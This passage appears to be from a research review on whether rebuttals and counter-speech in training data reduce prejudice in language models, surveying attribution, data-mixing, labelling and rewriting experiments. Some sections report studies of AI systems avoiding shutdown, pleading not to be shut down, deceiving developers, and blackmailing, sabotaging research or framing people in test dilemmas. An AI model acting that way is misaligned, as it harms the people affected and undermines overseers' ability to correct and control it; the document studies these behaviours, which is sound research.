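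Checking an attribution method properly requires retraining, which takes too much compute for large models. *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution* (2026) avoids retraining by fine-tuning models on invented facts, so that the documents stating each fact are its only possible source. Real stereotypes appear all over the web, so researchers can't isolate their sources this way, although they could invent both a group and a stereotype about it.

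In *Under the Influence*, Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026) did retrain, using small models in the style of GPT-2. They removed all the sentences they could identify that contained a certain grammatical pattern or fact, then trained a second model on the remaining text to confirm that it no longer learned it. They then checked whether influence functions identified the removed sentences as influential. On average the influential sentences were relevant, but many did not contain the pattern or fact itself. How many did depended on the pattern or fact being tested, the size of the model and the method used to approximate influence. This doesn't necessarily mean that the influence scores were wrong, since a model can learn a pattern partly from related sentences.

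The evaluation most relevant to counter-speech is *DATE-LM*, by Jiao, Pan and colleagues (2025). They hid fewer than 100 unsafe examples among 10,000 harmless conversations, fine-tuned models on the mixture, and tested whether attribution methods could find the unsafe ones. In a harder version, the harmless data included safe replies to toxic prompts, such as refusals. Like rebuttals that quote a slur, these examples contain or answer toxic text without endorsing it.

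Many of the attribution methods mistook these replies for unsafe examples. For a Llama model with a billion parameters, EK-FAC's accuracy score fell from 0.609 to 0.334, on a scale where 1 is perfect. The score for the moderation model WildGuard barely changed, from 0.827 to 0.817. Jiao and colleagues attribute the drop to the methods' sensitivity to similar style. But the benchmark compares the methods' results with safety labels and doesn't measure how each example affects the model. If training on a refusal that repeats a toxic request made toxic text slightly more likely, a high influence score would be correct.

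Different attribution methods also give different answers. Schoenegger and Roth (2026), in *On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods*, compared 12 methods on fine-tuned models with up to 8 billion parameters. Rankings agreed moderately among methods of the same type but poorly between types, with almost no correlation between methods based on gradients and those based on text similarity. Schoenegger and Roth warn that someone could choose whichever method supports the claim they want to make. Because prejudice is such a contested subject, a finding about it that depended on one method would deserve little confidence.

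### Does a rebuttal raise or lower prejudice?

In the single-parameter example, "G are not lazy" has an influence of −1 on the probability of "lazy" after "G are". The rebuttal "G are lazy? That's false" has an influence of +0.67, the same as an attack, because "lazy" follows "G are" in both. A reply that quotes a slur could likewise have a positive influence on prejudiced output. The same reply could also make the model more likely to reject the prejudiced claim when a user raises it, so the sign of its influence may depend on which output researchers choose to measure.

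Researchers could test these predictions by collecting attacks, rebuttals that quote the attack, rebuttals that don't, and neutral text about the same group, all of similar length and from similar sites. They could then estimate each document's influence on at least two outputs: the model completing a sentence with the stereotype, and the model agreeing with the stereotype when asked. If the balance prediction is right, both kinds of rebuttal would have a negative influence on agreement. If the association prediction is right, rebuttals that quote the attack would have a positive influence. If context matters most, the influence would be clearly negative only when the prompt resembles the place where the rebuttal appeared.

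The comparison needs a control, because any document containing "lazy" could make the word more likely in general. Sindlinger and colleagues subtract a sentence's influence on a matched sentence that lacks the property of interest. Here, one could subtract the influence on "H are lazy", where H is another group. Scoring each token separately may not reliably separate the effect of the quoted claim from that of the denial. Grosse and colleagues caution that the signs of single-token scores are hard to interpret, partly because each score also reflects information from the rest of the sequence.

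In the tail-patch test, which takes little compute, researchers would train the finished model for one step on a rebuttal and check whether the stereotype became more or less likely. *Data Attribution in Large Language Models via Bidirectional Gradient Optimization* (2026) compared this kind of score with full retraining and found it a meaningful measure of influence. A stronger check would be to retrain the model without a group of rebuttals, using several random seeds. Researchers would remove a group because a single document's effect is too small to separate from chance, and because a group can have effects that its members' individual scores don't capture.

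No published study appears to have traced prejudiced outputs back to training documents to test whether counter-speech offsets prejudiced text. Yahia and colleagues traced stereotypes to parts of a model rather than to documents. The safe replies in *DATE-LM* are a closer match, but they are fine-tuning data, and the benchmark does not measure whether they made prejudiced output more or less likely.

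The word order of a rebuttal may also matter. Grosse and colleagues found that training sequences had a significant influence only when phrases related to the prompt came before phrases related to the completion. A reply such as "Laziness has nothing to do with being G" names the trait before the group, so it might do little to promote "G are lazy" even though it mentions both.

A test on small models could give a misleading answer for large ones. When Grosse and colleagues traced an assistant's plea not to be shut down, the most influential training sequences for a model with 810 million parameters shared phrases with the plea, such as "continue existing". For a model with 52 billion parameters, the most influential sequences shared the plea's theme, and the top one was a scene from a novel in which a ship's computer faces separation from its crew. If the same holds for prejudice, a rebuttal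 that quotes an attack might strengthen the stereotype in a small model, because the words match, but weaken it in a large one.

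## Experiments that change the balance

Adding documents on one side of a question can greatly change which side a model's answers favour. In the largest experiment, documents that made up about 1% of the training text cut a model's rate of harmful choices from 45% to 9%. Documents on the other side had a much smaller effect, so the change did not depend only on the ratio of one kind to the other. That experiment concerned the behaviour of AI systems. Experiments on social bias have swapped gendered words or deleted hostile sentences, but none appears to have varied the number of rebuttals to attacks on a group of people.

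### Documents about good and bad AI

Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Pretraining*, asked whether models behave badly partly because the web contains so much writing about AI behaving badly. They trained models with 6.9 billion parameters on 500 billion tokens of web text, followed by midtraining, a final stretch of 50 billion tokens that included longer and higher-quality documents. The main models differed in their text about AI:

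- The baseline trained on unfiltered web text.
- For the filtered model, a list of terms removed most text about AI, favourable or not. The list caught about 9% of the pretraining documents, and the researchers replaced them with others from the same corpus.
- A third model trained on the unfiltered text plus "negative" documents, in which an AI acts against its developers' wishes, for example by deceiving them or avoiding shutdown.
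- A fourth trained on the unfiltered text plus "positive" documents, in which an AI in the same kind of situation acts as its developers would want.

Other language models wrote the added documents, which ranged from research papers and news articles to film plots and made up about 1% of the training text.

The test has 4,174 questions, each with two possible actions. In one question, an AI is designing its successor and can make it faithful to the developers' goals or secretly loyal to the AI's own. The prompt tells the model that it is an AI, and the score is how often it picks the misaligned action, averaged over eight versions of the prompt. For 2,671 of the questions, the researchers generated roughly 2,800 documents of each kind about similar situations. They generated none for the 1,503 held-out questions, which came from textbooks.

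| Text about AI | Matched questions, base model | Held-out questions, base model | Matched questions, after post-training | Held-out questions, after post-training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 45% | 40% | 35% | 29% |
| Filtered | 31% | 22% | 31% | 25% |
| Negative documents throughout | 51% | 40% | 27% | 19% |
| Negative documents in midtraining only | 67% | 60% | 45% | 38% |
| Negative documents after midtraining | 74% | 68% | 46% | 39% |
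| Positive documents throughout | 9% | 6% | 13% | 10% |
| Positive documents in midtraining only | 6% | 4% | 24% | 22% |
| Positive documents after midtraining | 1% | 1% | 15% | 13% |

When the documents appeared throughout training, the positive documents affected the held-out questions about as much as the matched ones. The negative documents had only a small effect on the matched questions and none on the held-out ones.

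Filtering added little once the positive documents had been added. A model trained with both filtering and positive documents chose the misaligned action 4% of the time on matched questions, compared with 9% for positive documents alone. After post-training, the model with both did slightly worse, at 16% compared with 13%. If prejudice worked the same way, adding counter-speech would matter more than removing prejudiced text.

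### Documents added late

The results depend on when the documents are added. For some models, Tice and colleagues added about 500 million tokens of documents during midtraining only. For others, they trained a finished base model on another billion tokens, half from the new documents and half repeated from midtraining.

Negative documents placed last in training raised the rate of misaligned choices on matched questions from 45% to 74%, while positive documents in the same position lowered it to 1%. These changes of 29 and 44 percentage points are much closer in size than the 6 and 36 points for documents spread throughout training. The positive documents still had the larger effect, especially when measured in odds. The late negative documents multiplied the odds of a misaligned choice by about 3.4, while the positive ones divided them by nearly 90.

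More negative text sometimes had less effect. The midtraining-only model, trained on 500 million tokens of negative documents, chose the misaligned action 67% of the time. The model with negative documents throughout was trained on the same 500 million tokens in midtraining, plus another 5 billion earlier, and chose it 51% of the time. Its rate fell sharply at the start of midtraining, although the share of negative documents stayed the same, and Tice and colleagues could not explain why. Long exposure may have taught the model to treat these documents as a distinct kind of text and to apply what it learned from them only in that context. This explanation would fit the context prediction, but nobody has tested it.

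The late documents also show that a corpus's effect on a model depends on the order of its documents as well as their overall balance. Two corpora with the same attacks and rebuttals could still produce different models if the rebuttals came at the end of one and the beginning of the other.

### What survived post-training

Tice and colleagues gave every model the same SFT and DPO. Afterwards, the model trained with positive documents throughout still did much better than the baseline on matched questions, scoring 13% compared with 35% (lower is better). A system prompt describing the model as helpful, honest and harmless lowered these figures to 9% and 34%. The effect also persisted after further fine-tuning on about 730 million tokens of multiple-choice questions and programming examples.

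The effect of positive documents lasted better when they were added early than when they were added in midtraining. During post-training, the rate rose from 6% to 24% in the midtraining-only model, compared with a rise from 9% to 13% in the model given the documents early. Part of the increase may come from the post-training data, whose safety examples mostly concerned toxicity and dangerous requests, not deception or the pursuit of power.

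After post-training, the model with negative documents throughout did better than the baseline, at 27%. Tice and colleagues suggest that early exposure to bad behaviour may make it easier for post-training to correct. The two models with late negative documents were both about ten points worse than the baseline. If the models had been measured only before post-training, all three would have looked worse than the baseline.

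### Why the positive documents had more effect

A simple balance rule predicts a much larger effect for the negative documents. Let $b$ be the baseline rate of misaligned choices, and $x$ the weight of the new documents relative to everything else that shapes the model's answer. Adding only positive documents or only negative ones would then give rates of

$$\frac{b}{1+x} \qquad\text{and}\qquad \frac{b+x}{1+x}$$

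With $b = 0.45$, the fall to 9% implies that $x = 4$. With the same weight of negative documents, the rate should have risen to 89%, but it rose only to 51%. For documents added after midtraining, the same calculation predicts 99%, but the actual rate was 74%.

This rule assumes that positive and negative documents have equally strong effects, which may be wrong. Many of the positive documents describe the misaligned option and explain why the AI rejected it, much as a rebuttal states a claim before refuting it. Tice and colleagues think this may be why adding documents worked better than filtering, which left the model with hardly any examples of such decisions. It less convincingly explains the gap between positive and negative documents, because the negative ones also explained why the AI avoided the alternative. No experiment compared positive documents that mention the rejected option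 with ones that don't, so the effect of mentioning it is unknown.

The documents also closely resemble the test. They cover the same situations as nearly two-thirds of the questions, and the held-out questions concern similar risks. Other positive material that Tice and colleagues tried in midtraining worked much less well. One set contained 5,219 public-domain stories rewritten to include a kindly AI, such as a version of *Huckleberry Finn* with a steadfast AI companion. At 881 million tokens, it was larger than the set of scenario documents, but most of its text was about plot and scenery. Tice and colleagues think similarity to the test may be the main reason for the difference. But the negative documents matched the same questions just as closely, so similarity may explain why the effects were large but not why they were unequal.

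The negative documents could also have been poor examples of how an assistant behaves. Some were science fiction or film plots, in which a rogue AI is often the villain. A model that has been told it is an AI assistant might treat such a character as a different sort of AI. If so, part of the asymmetry would come from how the negative documents were framed, not from a general advantage of positive text.

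Chance is another possible explanation, because each condition had only one training run. Each run took about 20,000 hours of processor time and cost roughly $35,000. The published error bars cover only differences between prompts. If scores on this test vary between runs by about four points, as overall CrowS-Pairs scores did for Yahia and colleagues, the fall from 45% to 9% is far too large to be chance, but the rise from 45% to 51% might be. The evidence that the balance rule fails is stronger than the evidence for the exact size of the asymmetry, because the score with negative documents was so far below the predicted 89%.

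### From AI assistants to groups of people

These results may not carry over to prejudice, because the documents describe how AIs behave and the prompt casts the model as an AI. A document about G mainly affects what the model predicts about G, and nobody asks the model to answer as a member of that group. In the source mixture described earlier, the positive documents change the model's predictions about one source, the AI assistant, while a rebuttal on a forum changes its predictions about people on that forum. The closest equivalent for prejudice would be documents that show AI assistants rejecting stereotypes, which could affect a chatbot's answers without changing how the model completes "G are".

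Text about AI behaviour is also easier to isolate. A keyword search found most of it, but no keyword search would find the obituaries and novels that contribute to stereotypes. The AI documents also seem to have had a narrow effect. The positive ones lowered the base model's scores for manipulativeness and psychopathy on a personality test, but hardly changed broader traits such as extraversion. Post-training removed most of the differences between models.

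Finally, the model must choose between two actions that the test describes in full. This is more like asking whether a model agrees with a statement than like StereoSet or CrowS-Pairs, so the experiment is better evidence about stance than about association.

### Swapping "he" for "she"

Experiments on social bias have mostly changed associations. In counterfactual data augmentation, researchers copy each sentence that mentions a group and change the group in the copy, so they would add "she is a surgeon" to data that contains "he is a surgeon". The new sentence works like an alternative account, the form of counter-speech that never mentions the stereotype, because it describes a woman as a surgeon without disputing the idea that surgeons are men.

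In *Pythia*, Biderman, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2023) ran an early experiment on next-token models that replaced words without keeping the originals. They started from copies of four of their models, with between 70 million and 6.9 billion parameters, saved before the end of pretraining. They then repeated the last 7% of training on the same text in the same order, but with masculine pronouns changed to feminine ones. For a model with 1.4 billion parameters, they also did this for the last 21%.

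On WinoBias, a test of which pronoun a model links with an occupation, models of every size chose the stereotyped pronoun less often after the change, and the largest went from favouring stereotypes to favouring their opposites. Gender bias scores on CrowS-Pairs also fell at every size, most clearly in the larger models, which had started out more biased. The models became only slightly worse at predicting ordinary text.

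Only the pronouns differed, so they must have caused the change, apart from any randomness in training. They reversed the largest model's preference even though they were altered only in the last 7% of training. This fits the strong effect of late documents in Tice and colleagues' experiment.

However, the swap made feminine pronouns dominant in the final stretch instead of balancing the text, so the models may have learned to predict "she" almost everywhere. That would lower the score on items where the stereotype is male, even if the models' association between the occupation and gender hadn't changed. Biderman and colleagues also noticed that CrowS-Pairs scores fluctuated during training, and could not tell whether the models were changing or the test was unreliable.

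### Gender swaps with a control

A newer study, *Bias Dynamics in BabyLMs* (Trhlik, Caines and Buttery, 2026), keeps both versions of each sentence and tests whether the swapping itself makes the difference. It used small masked models, similar to BERT, trained on 100 million words of children's books, subtitles, speech to children, Wikipedia and similar text. Each run took about 30 hours of processor time, compared with more than 500 for BERT. Words for men made up 2.07% of the corpus, and words for women 1.03%.

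The researchers added a gender-swapped copy of every sentence that contained a gendered word, which made the corpus 59% larger. For the control, they duplicated the same number of randomly chosen sentences. They measured bias as the average of the StereoSet and CrowS-Pairs scores and compared the models over the same number of training steps. Swapping clearly limited bias, while duplication had only a small effect. Repeating the gender-swap run with four random seeds gave consistent results.

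The control matters because models that are better at language tend to score as more biased. The correlation between language ability and bias score was 0.75 among 16 standard models and 0.83 among nine models built for small corpora. Any change that makes a model worse at language might therefore seem to reduce prejudice. Here, swapping and duplication reduced language ability by similar amounts, so lost ability can't explain the much larger fall in bias from swapping.

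In a broader version, a separate language model randomly changed references to gender and race in the corpus. This lowered bias more than the gender swaps did and slightly improved language ability. Trhlik and colleagues suggest that it helped by covering more groups and making the sentences more varied.

Classifiers flagged 3.39% of the training sentences as toxic or hateful, and removing them lowered bias substantially. Removing the same number of other sentences reduced language ability by a similar amount but lowered bias less. Toxic text therefore seems to contribute to stereotype scores, at least in small models. Having a language model rewrite the toxic sentences lowered bias only slightly.

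The filtering changed the balance of attacks and replies by an unknown amount. The filter judged each sentence separately, so it would have deleted an angry reply along with the attack but kept a calm one. Some replies may therefore have stayed in the corpus after the remark they answered was deleted. Filtering by sentence could be better than deleting whole pages for reducing attacks while keeping counter-speech, though the study did not test this.

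The models' design also limits what the results imply about chatbots. In "G are lazy? That's false", the denial can affect how a masked model fills in "lazy", but a next-token model predicts that word before it reaches the denial. Averaging the two bias scores may also hide differences between them. In the ten-seed comparison by Yahia and colleagues, the seeds closest to neutral on CrowS-Pairs were not the ones closest on StereoSet. Trhlik and colleagues recommend using small models to find promising methods, which researchers would then have to confirm in larger ones.

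### Partisan tweets

Experiments with partisan text come closer to real hostility between groups. Shangbin Feng and colleagues found in 2023 that further pretraining on partisan news and social media posts could shift a model's political leaning. In *Generative language models exhibit social identity biases* (2024), Hu, Kyrychenko and colleagues used posts by American Republicans and Democrats to study how models write about "us" and "them".

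The researchers had models complete sentences beginning "We are" and "They are", and a classifier labelled each sentence positive, neutral or negative. They then trained models from the GPT-2, BLOOM and BLOOMZ families on the partisan posts. The odds of a negative sentence were 83% higher for "they" than for "we" before this training and 550% higher afterwards. The odds of a positive sentence were 86% higher for "we" than for "they" before and 361% higher afterwards. This was further next-token training with no human labels, so it resembles late pretraining more than ordinary post-training.

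To see which text was responsible, Hu and colleagues trained the smallest GPT-2 again on versions of the posts with some sentences removed. They kept all, half or none of the negative sentences about "them", the positive sentences about "us", or both:

- Keeping half of the sentences of either type left both biases only slightly lower.
- Keeping none of one type lowered them further.
- Keeping none of either type brought them down to about the level of the original GPT-2 or below, and almost removed the preference for "us" in positive sentences.

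This is the closest thing to a dose experiment on hostility towards other groups, and the effect doesn't look proportional to the amount of hostile text removed. If the model had copied the posts' frequencies exactly, removing half of the negative sentences about "them" would have halved the odds of it writing one, but the odds fell only slightly. This could mean that a moderate amount of hostile text is enough for a model to learn hostility, in which case a modest shift in the balance would achieve little.

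The result may instead reflect how Hu and colleagues selected the sentences. They looked for words meaning "we" or "they" and judged each sentence's tone with a dictionary-based tool, while a different classifier scored the models' output. The tool may have missed sarcasm and insults that depend on context, leaving much of the hostile text in place. The comparison also used a single model with 124 million parameters, and a larger one may respond to hostile text differently.

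The measure would treat some counter-speech as hostility. For example, a model trained on Democratic posts generated a sentence accusing "them" of having spent decades on a list of anti-LGBTQ hate groups, which is negative about an out-group but also condemns prejudice. Deleting all such sentences would remove both attacks and some of the angriest replies to them, so the experiment can't show whether the replies made the model more or less hostile. It does suggest that condemning people, rather than refuting what they said, could reduce one prejudice while making the model more hostile to out-groups in general.

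Removing positive sentences about "us" reduced bias, even though those sentences attack nobody. A model trained on a corpus with no attacks on a group could therefore still learn to favour others over that group.

### Attacks and rebuttals

No published experiment appears to have trained language models on different ratios of attacks to rebuttals about the same group of people. Two studies each include one part of the design that such an experiment would need.

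*Detecting Unintended Social Bias in Toxic Language Datasets* (2022) used real counter-speech to train a classifier to detect biased comments. The classifier had learned to flag comments merely for mentioning Muslims, Black people or white people. The researchers added replies to hate speech against groups including Muslims, women and Jews, and labelled these replies as unbiased. This made the classifier much less likely to flag a comment just for naming a group. However, the benefit came from labelled examples, and pretraining text has no such labels.

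*Layer of Truth* (2025) varies the ratio of false to true text, but for factual claims. It continues a model's pretraining on text about a fixed set of claims, with the false version making up 10%, 50%, 90% or 100% of the examples, and compares the model's preference for the true and false completions. The same design could test prejudice if attacks replaced the false statements and rebuttals replaced the true ones. It would need at least two kinds of rebuttal. One kind, such as "G are as hard-working as anyone", would give the statement a different ending without quoting the false version, as the true statements in *Layer of Truth* do. Another, such as "It's a myth that G are lazy", would test whether repeating the claim weakens the effect. The experiment would also have to mix in ordinary text to resemble a web corpus, because the training text in *Layer of Truth* consists entirely of the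 disputed claims.

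## Experiments that change the framing

Developers can keep harmful text in a corpus and add a label or warning, or they can rewrite it to include an explanation of the harm. Labels have cut toxic output by more than half, but mainly when the prompt also contains the label. One study compared raw, filtered and rewritten text. Rewriting harmful pages made a model safer than leaving them unchanged, while deleting them made it less safe. These experiments concern toxicity, dangerous requests, false facts and the behaviour of AI systems, but none tested whether people's real replies to attacks on a group change a model's stance.

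### Labels for toxic text

Gehman and colleagues tried an early version in 2020 by training GPT-2 further on documents that began with a tag meaning "toxic" or "nontoxic". Prabhumoye, Patwary and colleagues (2023), in *Adding Instructions during Pretraining*, used labels from the start of pretraining. They split a corpus of web pages, books and other sources into passages of 2,000 tokens and scored each passage with Perspective API. They classed passages scoring 0.5 or more as toxic (about 4%) and those scoring below 0.1 as clean (about 35%), and left the rest unchanged.

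The study tested two kinds of label. MEDA puts "toxicity: 0.5" before toxic passages and "toxicity: 0.1" before clean ones. INST uses a sentence, such as "This is a toxic post" or "This is a non-toxic post". Both methods labelled 90% of the toxic passages. INST also labelled 90% of the clean passages, and MEDA labelled half of them. For comparison, the researchers trained models on a corpus in which clean passages replaced the toxic ones. The table gives the average fall in toxicity probability, relative to ordinary training, for models with 357 million or 1.3 billion parameters:

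| Method | No label in the prompt | "Non-toxic" label in the prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Toxic passages replaced | 17% | Not applicable |
| MEDA | About 11% | 54% |
| INST | About 7% | 61% |

Both methods did worse than replacing the toxic passages when the prompt had no label, but far better when it had one. INST's advantage with a label persisted in a model with 8.3 billion parameters.

An example from the paper shows that a less toxic continuation doesn't necessarily take a different stance. The prompt describes a woman's "own assertion that all African-Americans", and the ordinary model continues that they "are lazy" and should all live in public housing. The INST model, given the non-toxic label, continues with her asserting that African-Americans in Philadelphia "have been treated as equals" in voting rights. The second continuation is politer, but it doesn't rebut the stereotype, and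 people could use the same claim to deny that discrimination exists.

*Pretraining Language Models with Human Preferences* (Korbak, Shi and colleagues, 2023) tested conditional training, which puts a "good" tag before each training sentence that a classifier scores as low enough in toxicity and a "bad" tag before every other sentence. After training, the model generates text following a "good" tag. In a model with 124 million parameters, the average toxicity score of generated text fell from 0.0141 to 0.0011. Filtering reduced toxicity the second most, but it made the model worse at predicting the last word of a passage, while conditional training did not. The tagged model was still vulnerable to deliberate attack, and its toxicity kept rising over ten rounds in which another model searched for prompts that produced offensive replies.

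### Why the benefit depends on the label

A label works like the name of a source. Suppose that in the earlier example all 600 attacks start with a "bad" tag and all 400 rebuttals start with a "good" tag. An ideal model completes "G are" with "lazy" after the bad tag and with "not" after the good one. Because each tag predicts what follows, training rewards the model for keeping the two kinds of text apart, but not for endorsing the claim less often overall. If the prompt has no tag and the model weighs the two possibilities by their frequency, it again completes the phrase with "lazy" 60% of the time.

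A model trained only on tagged text may handle untagged text badly, because it has never trained on any. Korbak's thesis, *Aligning language models with human preferences* (2024), suggests this as the reason for a small loss of general ability. When generating text for the toxicity tests, the researchers also set the probability of both tags to zero, so that the model could not produce a "bad" tag partway through and continue with a toxic sentence.

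Prabhumoye and colleagues left some passages of every kind unlabelled so that their models would also work without labels. Under INST, about 0.6% of the unlabelled passages were toxic, compared with 4% of the whole corpus. A model that treated labelled and unlabelled text as entirely separate might have become much less toxic even without a label in the prompt, but toxicity probability fell by only about 7%. One possible reason is that what the model learned from labelled toxic text also affected its output in other contexts. Another is that INST also labelled most of the clean passages, which reduced their share of the unlabelled text from 35% to 5%.

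Short prompts may make the problem worse. In experiments with artificial languages, *When Does Metadata Conditioning (NOT) Work for Language Model Pre-Training?* (2025) found that models trained with labels were worse than models trained without them at inferring hidden features of a text from a short, unlabeled prompt. The gap closed with longer prompts. A bare question about a group gives a model little context, so this weakness could matter for prejudice. One remedy is to remove the labels for the last part of pretraining, as *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training* (2025) did with web addresses.

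Labelling only the bad examples can make a model behave better when the label is absent. *Inoculation Prompting* (2025) fine-tuned models on insecure code, which can make a model misbehave in unrelated ways. When the training examples came with an instruction calling the assistant malicious and evil, the models rarely misbehaved without that instruction. The instruction "You are evil" brought the bad behaviour back, and "You write insecure code" and even "You write secure code" did so to some extent. Labelling prejudiced text this way might confine the prejudice to certain contexts, but those contexts could be broader than the developer intended.

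### Warnings around a false claim

Slocum and colleagues put disclaimers on false documents, but these had little effect on belief in plausible claims. In *Negation Neglect*, Mayne, McKinney and colleagues (2026) tried much heavier warnings. They fine-tuned a large open model, Qwen3.5-397B, on documents about invented events, such as Ed Sheeran winning the 100 metres at the 2024 Olympics, and asked it 50 questions about each claim.

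| Training documents | Answers that treat the claim as true |
|---|---|
| None | 2.5% |
| Claim presented as true | 92.4% |
| Same documents, with warnings before and after | 88.6% |
| Warnings plus the true version of events | 39.9% |
| Claim denied within the sentence | 0% and 7% (two claims) |

The model could interpret the warnings, since it treated the claims as true only 15.3% of the time when the same documents appeared in its prompt instead of its training data. Putting warnings immediately before and after every sentence that mentioned a claim didn't help much either. Labelling the claims as fiction also failed in a smaller model.

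This supports the earlier argument that the position of a denial matters. "G are lazy? That's false" resembles the warnings that failed, while "G are not lazy" resembles the denials that worked. The effect may differ in size in pretraining, where a model trains on many documents about the same subject. In a small test, the researchers tried to teach a model what such warnings mean by training it on warnings about many different facts, with mixed or negative results.

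In an online discussion of the paper, one of the researchers recalled an unpublished experiment that fine-tuned on equal numbers of documents that asserted a claim and documents that denied it in the same sentence that mentioned it. For the more outlandish claims, belief ended up near zero, rather than the roughly one half expected if it simply followed the balance of documents. However, those claims already conflicted with what the model had learned, and a familiar stereotype may conflict with it much less.

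The wording of a warning may also matter. In a small, informal follow-up, the online commenter gabeorosan found that a rebuttal from a credible expert lowered belief more than a bare statement that the document was false.

### Rewriting harmful pages

In *Safety Pretraining*, Maini, Goyal and colleagues (2025) replaced harmful web pages with new text that explains the harm. They first scored pages from 0 (safe) to 5 (highly unsafe). Stereotypes and prejudiced remarks without aggressive intent score 3, slurs score 4, and hate speech scores 5. The scale also covers violence, sexual content, crime and risky advice. A language model and a smaller classifier each scored the corpus, and the researchers used the higher score, which catches more harmful pages but also flags some harmless ones.

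They then prepared four kinds of training data:

- **Rewritten pages.** Llama 3.1 8B rewrote pages with scores of 1 to 3 in formats such as a textbook chapter, a podcast or a conversation between a parent and child. Its instructions were to keep the main ideas, explain why any sensitive idea is sensitive, and make each sentence safe to read on its own.
- **Refusals.** Pages with scores of 4 or 5 became dialogues in which a user asks for something harmful and an assistant politely declines and explains why.
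- **Moral education.** Llama turned those dialogues into articles about the ethical principle involved.
- **Tags.** A special tag meaning "potentially unsafe content" appeared at random points in harmful text, making up about 5% of positions. The model could then use a search method called SafeBeam, which compares several possible continuations at each step and discards the half most likely to lead to the tag.

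In one of the paper's examples, the original page shows a postcard of the 1920 lynchings in Duluth, Minnesota, and notes that such postcards were popular souvenirs. In the rewritten version, a child asks about the picture and a parent explains that lynching was connected to racism. The original page documents racism without endorsing it, so the method rewrites some text that only mentions prejudice as well as text that expresses it. The part of the conversation printed in the paper leaves out the town and the year.

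The researchers pretrained models with 1.7 billion parameters on different combinations of this data. After post-training that included safety examples, all of them refused nearly every harmful request. The researchers then fine-tuned the models on school mathematics, which is harmless but can undo safety training, and measured how often they complied with harmful requests:

| Pretraining text | Harmful requests that succeeded |
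|---|---|
| Raw web text | 38.8% |
| Only pages with a score of 0 | 43.8% |
| Plus rewritten pages | 33.6% |
| Plus refusals | 25.1% |
| Plus moral education | 20.0% |
| Plus tags, using SafeBeam | About 8% |

Filtering alone made the model 5 points worse than one trained on raw text, and adding rewritten pages made it 5 points better. Maini and colleagues think the filtered model did badly because it had never trained on harmful text and so had not learned to respond to it. The tags also worked better in pretraining than when they appeared only in post-training, where the success rate was about 30%.

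Each row adds an ingredient to the one above, and the researchers did not remove ingredients one at a time from the full recipe, so each ingredient's measured effect could depend on the order in which they were added. Adding moral education after refusals lowered the rate by 5.1 points, but it might have lowered it more on its own. Refusals are also the ingredient most like the test, which measures whether models turn down harmful requests.

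The comparison also doesn't isolate the effect of the explanations, because the rewritten pages differ from the originals in wording, tone and format, and no model was trained on pages rewritten without an explanation. *Generative Data Refinement* (2025) describes a related approach, in which a general-purpose language model removes toxicity from web text so that developers can still train on it. For prejudiced text, that could leave a polite version of the same claim. Rewriting toxic sentences only slightly lowered the bias scores of Trhlik and colleagues' small models, which is a reason to doubt that politeness is enough.

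### When to introduce the new text

Several of the same researchers then tested when in pretraining this material should appear. In *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?*, Sam, Goyal and colleagues (2026) trained models of the same size on 600 billion tokens. Each model trained only on safe pages until the new material was added, which happened after 0%, 20% or 60% of training, or never.

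With ordinary text generation, the models that started at 20% or 60% were the safest, both after pretraining and after post-training. The model trained only on safe pages was the least safe straight after pretraining. After the researchers fine-tuned the models on mathematics, starting at 20% worked best. With SafeBeam, which uses the tags, starting from the beginning worked best at all three stages. Starting early also made it easier for a simple classifier to separate safe from harmful text using the model's internal activations, especially when the data included tags.

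Similarly, Korbak and colleagues found that in their much smaller models, using tags throughout pretraining reduced toxicity more than introducing them halfway through or for the last tenth. Their models always generated text after a "good" tag, so this matches the SafeBeam result. A model probably needs long exposure to learn exactly what a tag means, and that knowledge helps only if the tag is used in generation.

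The evidence for a delayed start is weaker. Models that received the new material later also trained on less of it, so timing and quantity changed together. Sam and colleagues point out that safety did not rise steadily with quantity, which suggests that timing has some effect of its own. But their error bars reflect repeated sampling from the same models, so they don't measure how much results would vary between pretraining runs. Every model that received the new material also kept receiving it until the end of training, so the experiment can't show whether the effects of early exposure would last if the material stopped, as it might if a developer changed its data sources.

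### Reasons compared with examples

*Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) compared explanations with examples more directly. The researchers work at Anthropic, which develops Claude, and they further trained existing Claude models instead of pretraining new ones from scratch. The tests were fictional dilemmas in which an AI could reach its goal by blackmailing someone, sabotaging research or framing someone for a crime. Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved in 22% of them.

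Training on about 30 million tokens of similar dilemmas, in which the assistant always behaved well, lowered the rate only to 15%. The researchers then generated new responses with instructions to think carefully about ethics, and removed the instructions before training. These responses made the same good choices but explained more of the reasoning behind them, and the best set lowered the rate to about 3%.

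In a very different dataset, a user faces an ethical dilemma and the assistant gives advice. Three million tokens of these conversations did as well as 85 million tokens of the dilemmas with reasoning, with a rate of about 1%, and the model trained on the advice also did better on a broader audit. In the final step of making the dataset, Claude rewrote the advice to fit its constitution, Anthropic's statement of how Claude should behave. Without that step, the rate was 19%.

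In a separate test, training on documents about the constitution and stories about well-behaved AIs also cut the blackmail rate, from 65% to 19%. The stories narrated the characters' reasons as well as their actions.

By analogy, a reply that explains why a stereotype is wrong might teach a model more than one that only condemns it. But the rewriting changed the general quality of the responses as well as their reasoning, so the reasoning may not explain the whole effect. The training text also differed from forum replies in that it showed how an AI should act, not how one person answers another.

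### How close these frames come to real replies

Real counter-speech differs from all of these frames in who writes it, where it appears and how regular it is:

| Frame | Writer | Position | Format |
|---|---|---|---|
| Toxicity labels and tags | Classifier | Before or inside the harmful text | Fixed |
| Warnings on false documents | Researchers | Around the claim | Fairly regular |
| Rewritten pages, refusals and moral education | Language model | In place of the harmful text | Several styles with shared rules |
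| Advice on dilemmas | Language model | Separate from any harmful text | Conversation |
| Real counter-speech | People who object | After the attack or in another document | None |

Labels are the furthest from real replies. They appear before most of the text they describe, so a model can use them to predict it. INST also attached them to 90% of toxic passages, whereas many attacks get no reply. Consistent wording seems to matter too. When Prabhumoye and colleagues replaced MEDA's two fixed values with each passage's exact score, a small model's toxicity probability fell by 7% instead of 36%. People's objections vary far more than scores do, so what they have in common may be harder for a model to learn.

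Rewritten pages and moral education resemble educational articles about prejudice more than other kinds of counter-speech. They are calmer than most forum replies, and they can't quote an attack to answer it because each sentence has to be safe on its own. They also replace the harmful page, while real counter-speech leaves the attack in the corpus. To test whether explanations offset attacks, researchers would need to add the rewritten pages to the raw ones, a combination that Maini and colleagues did not include in their comparison.

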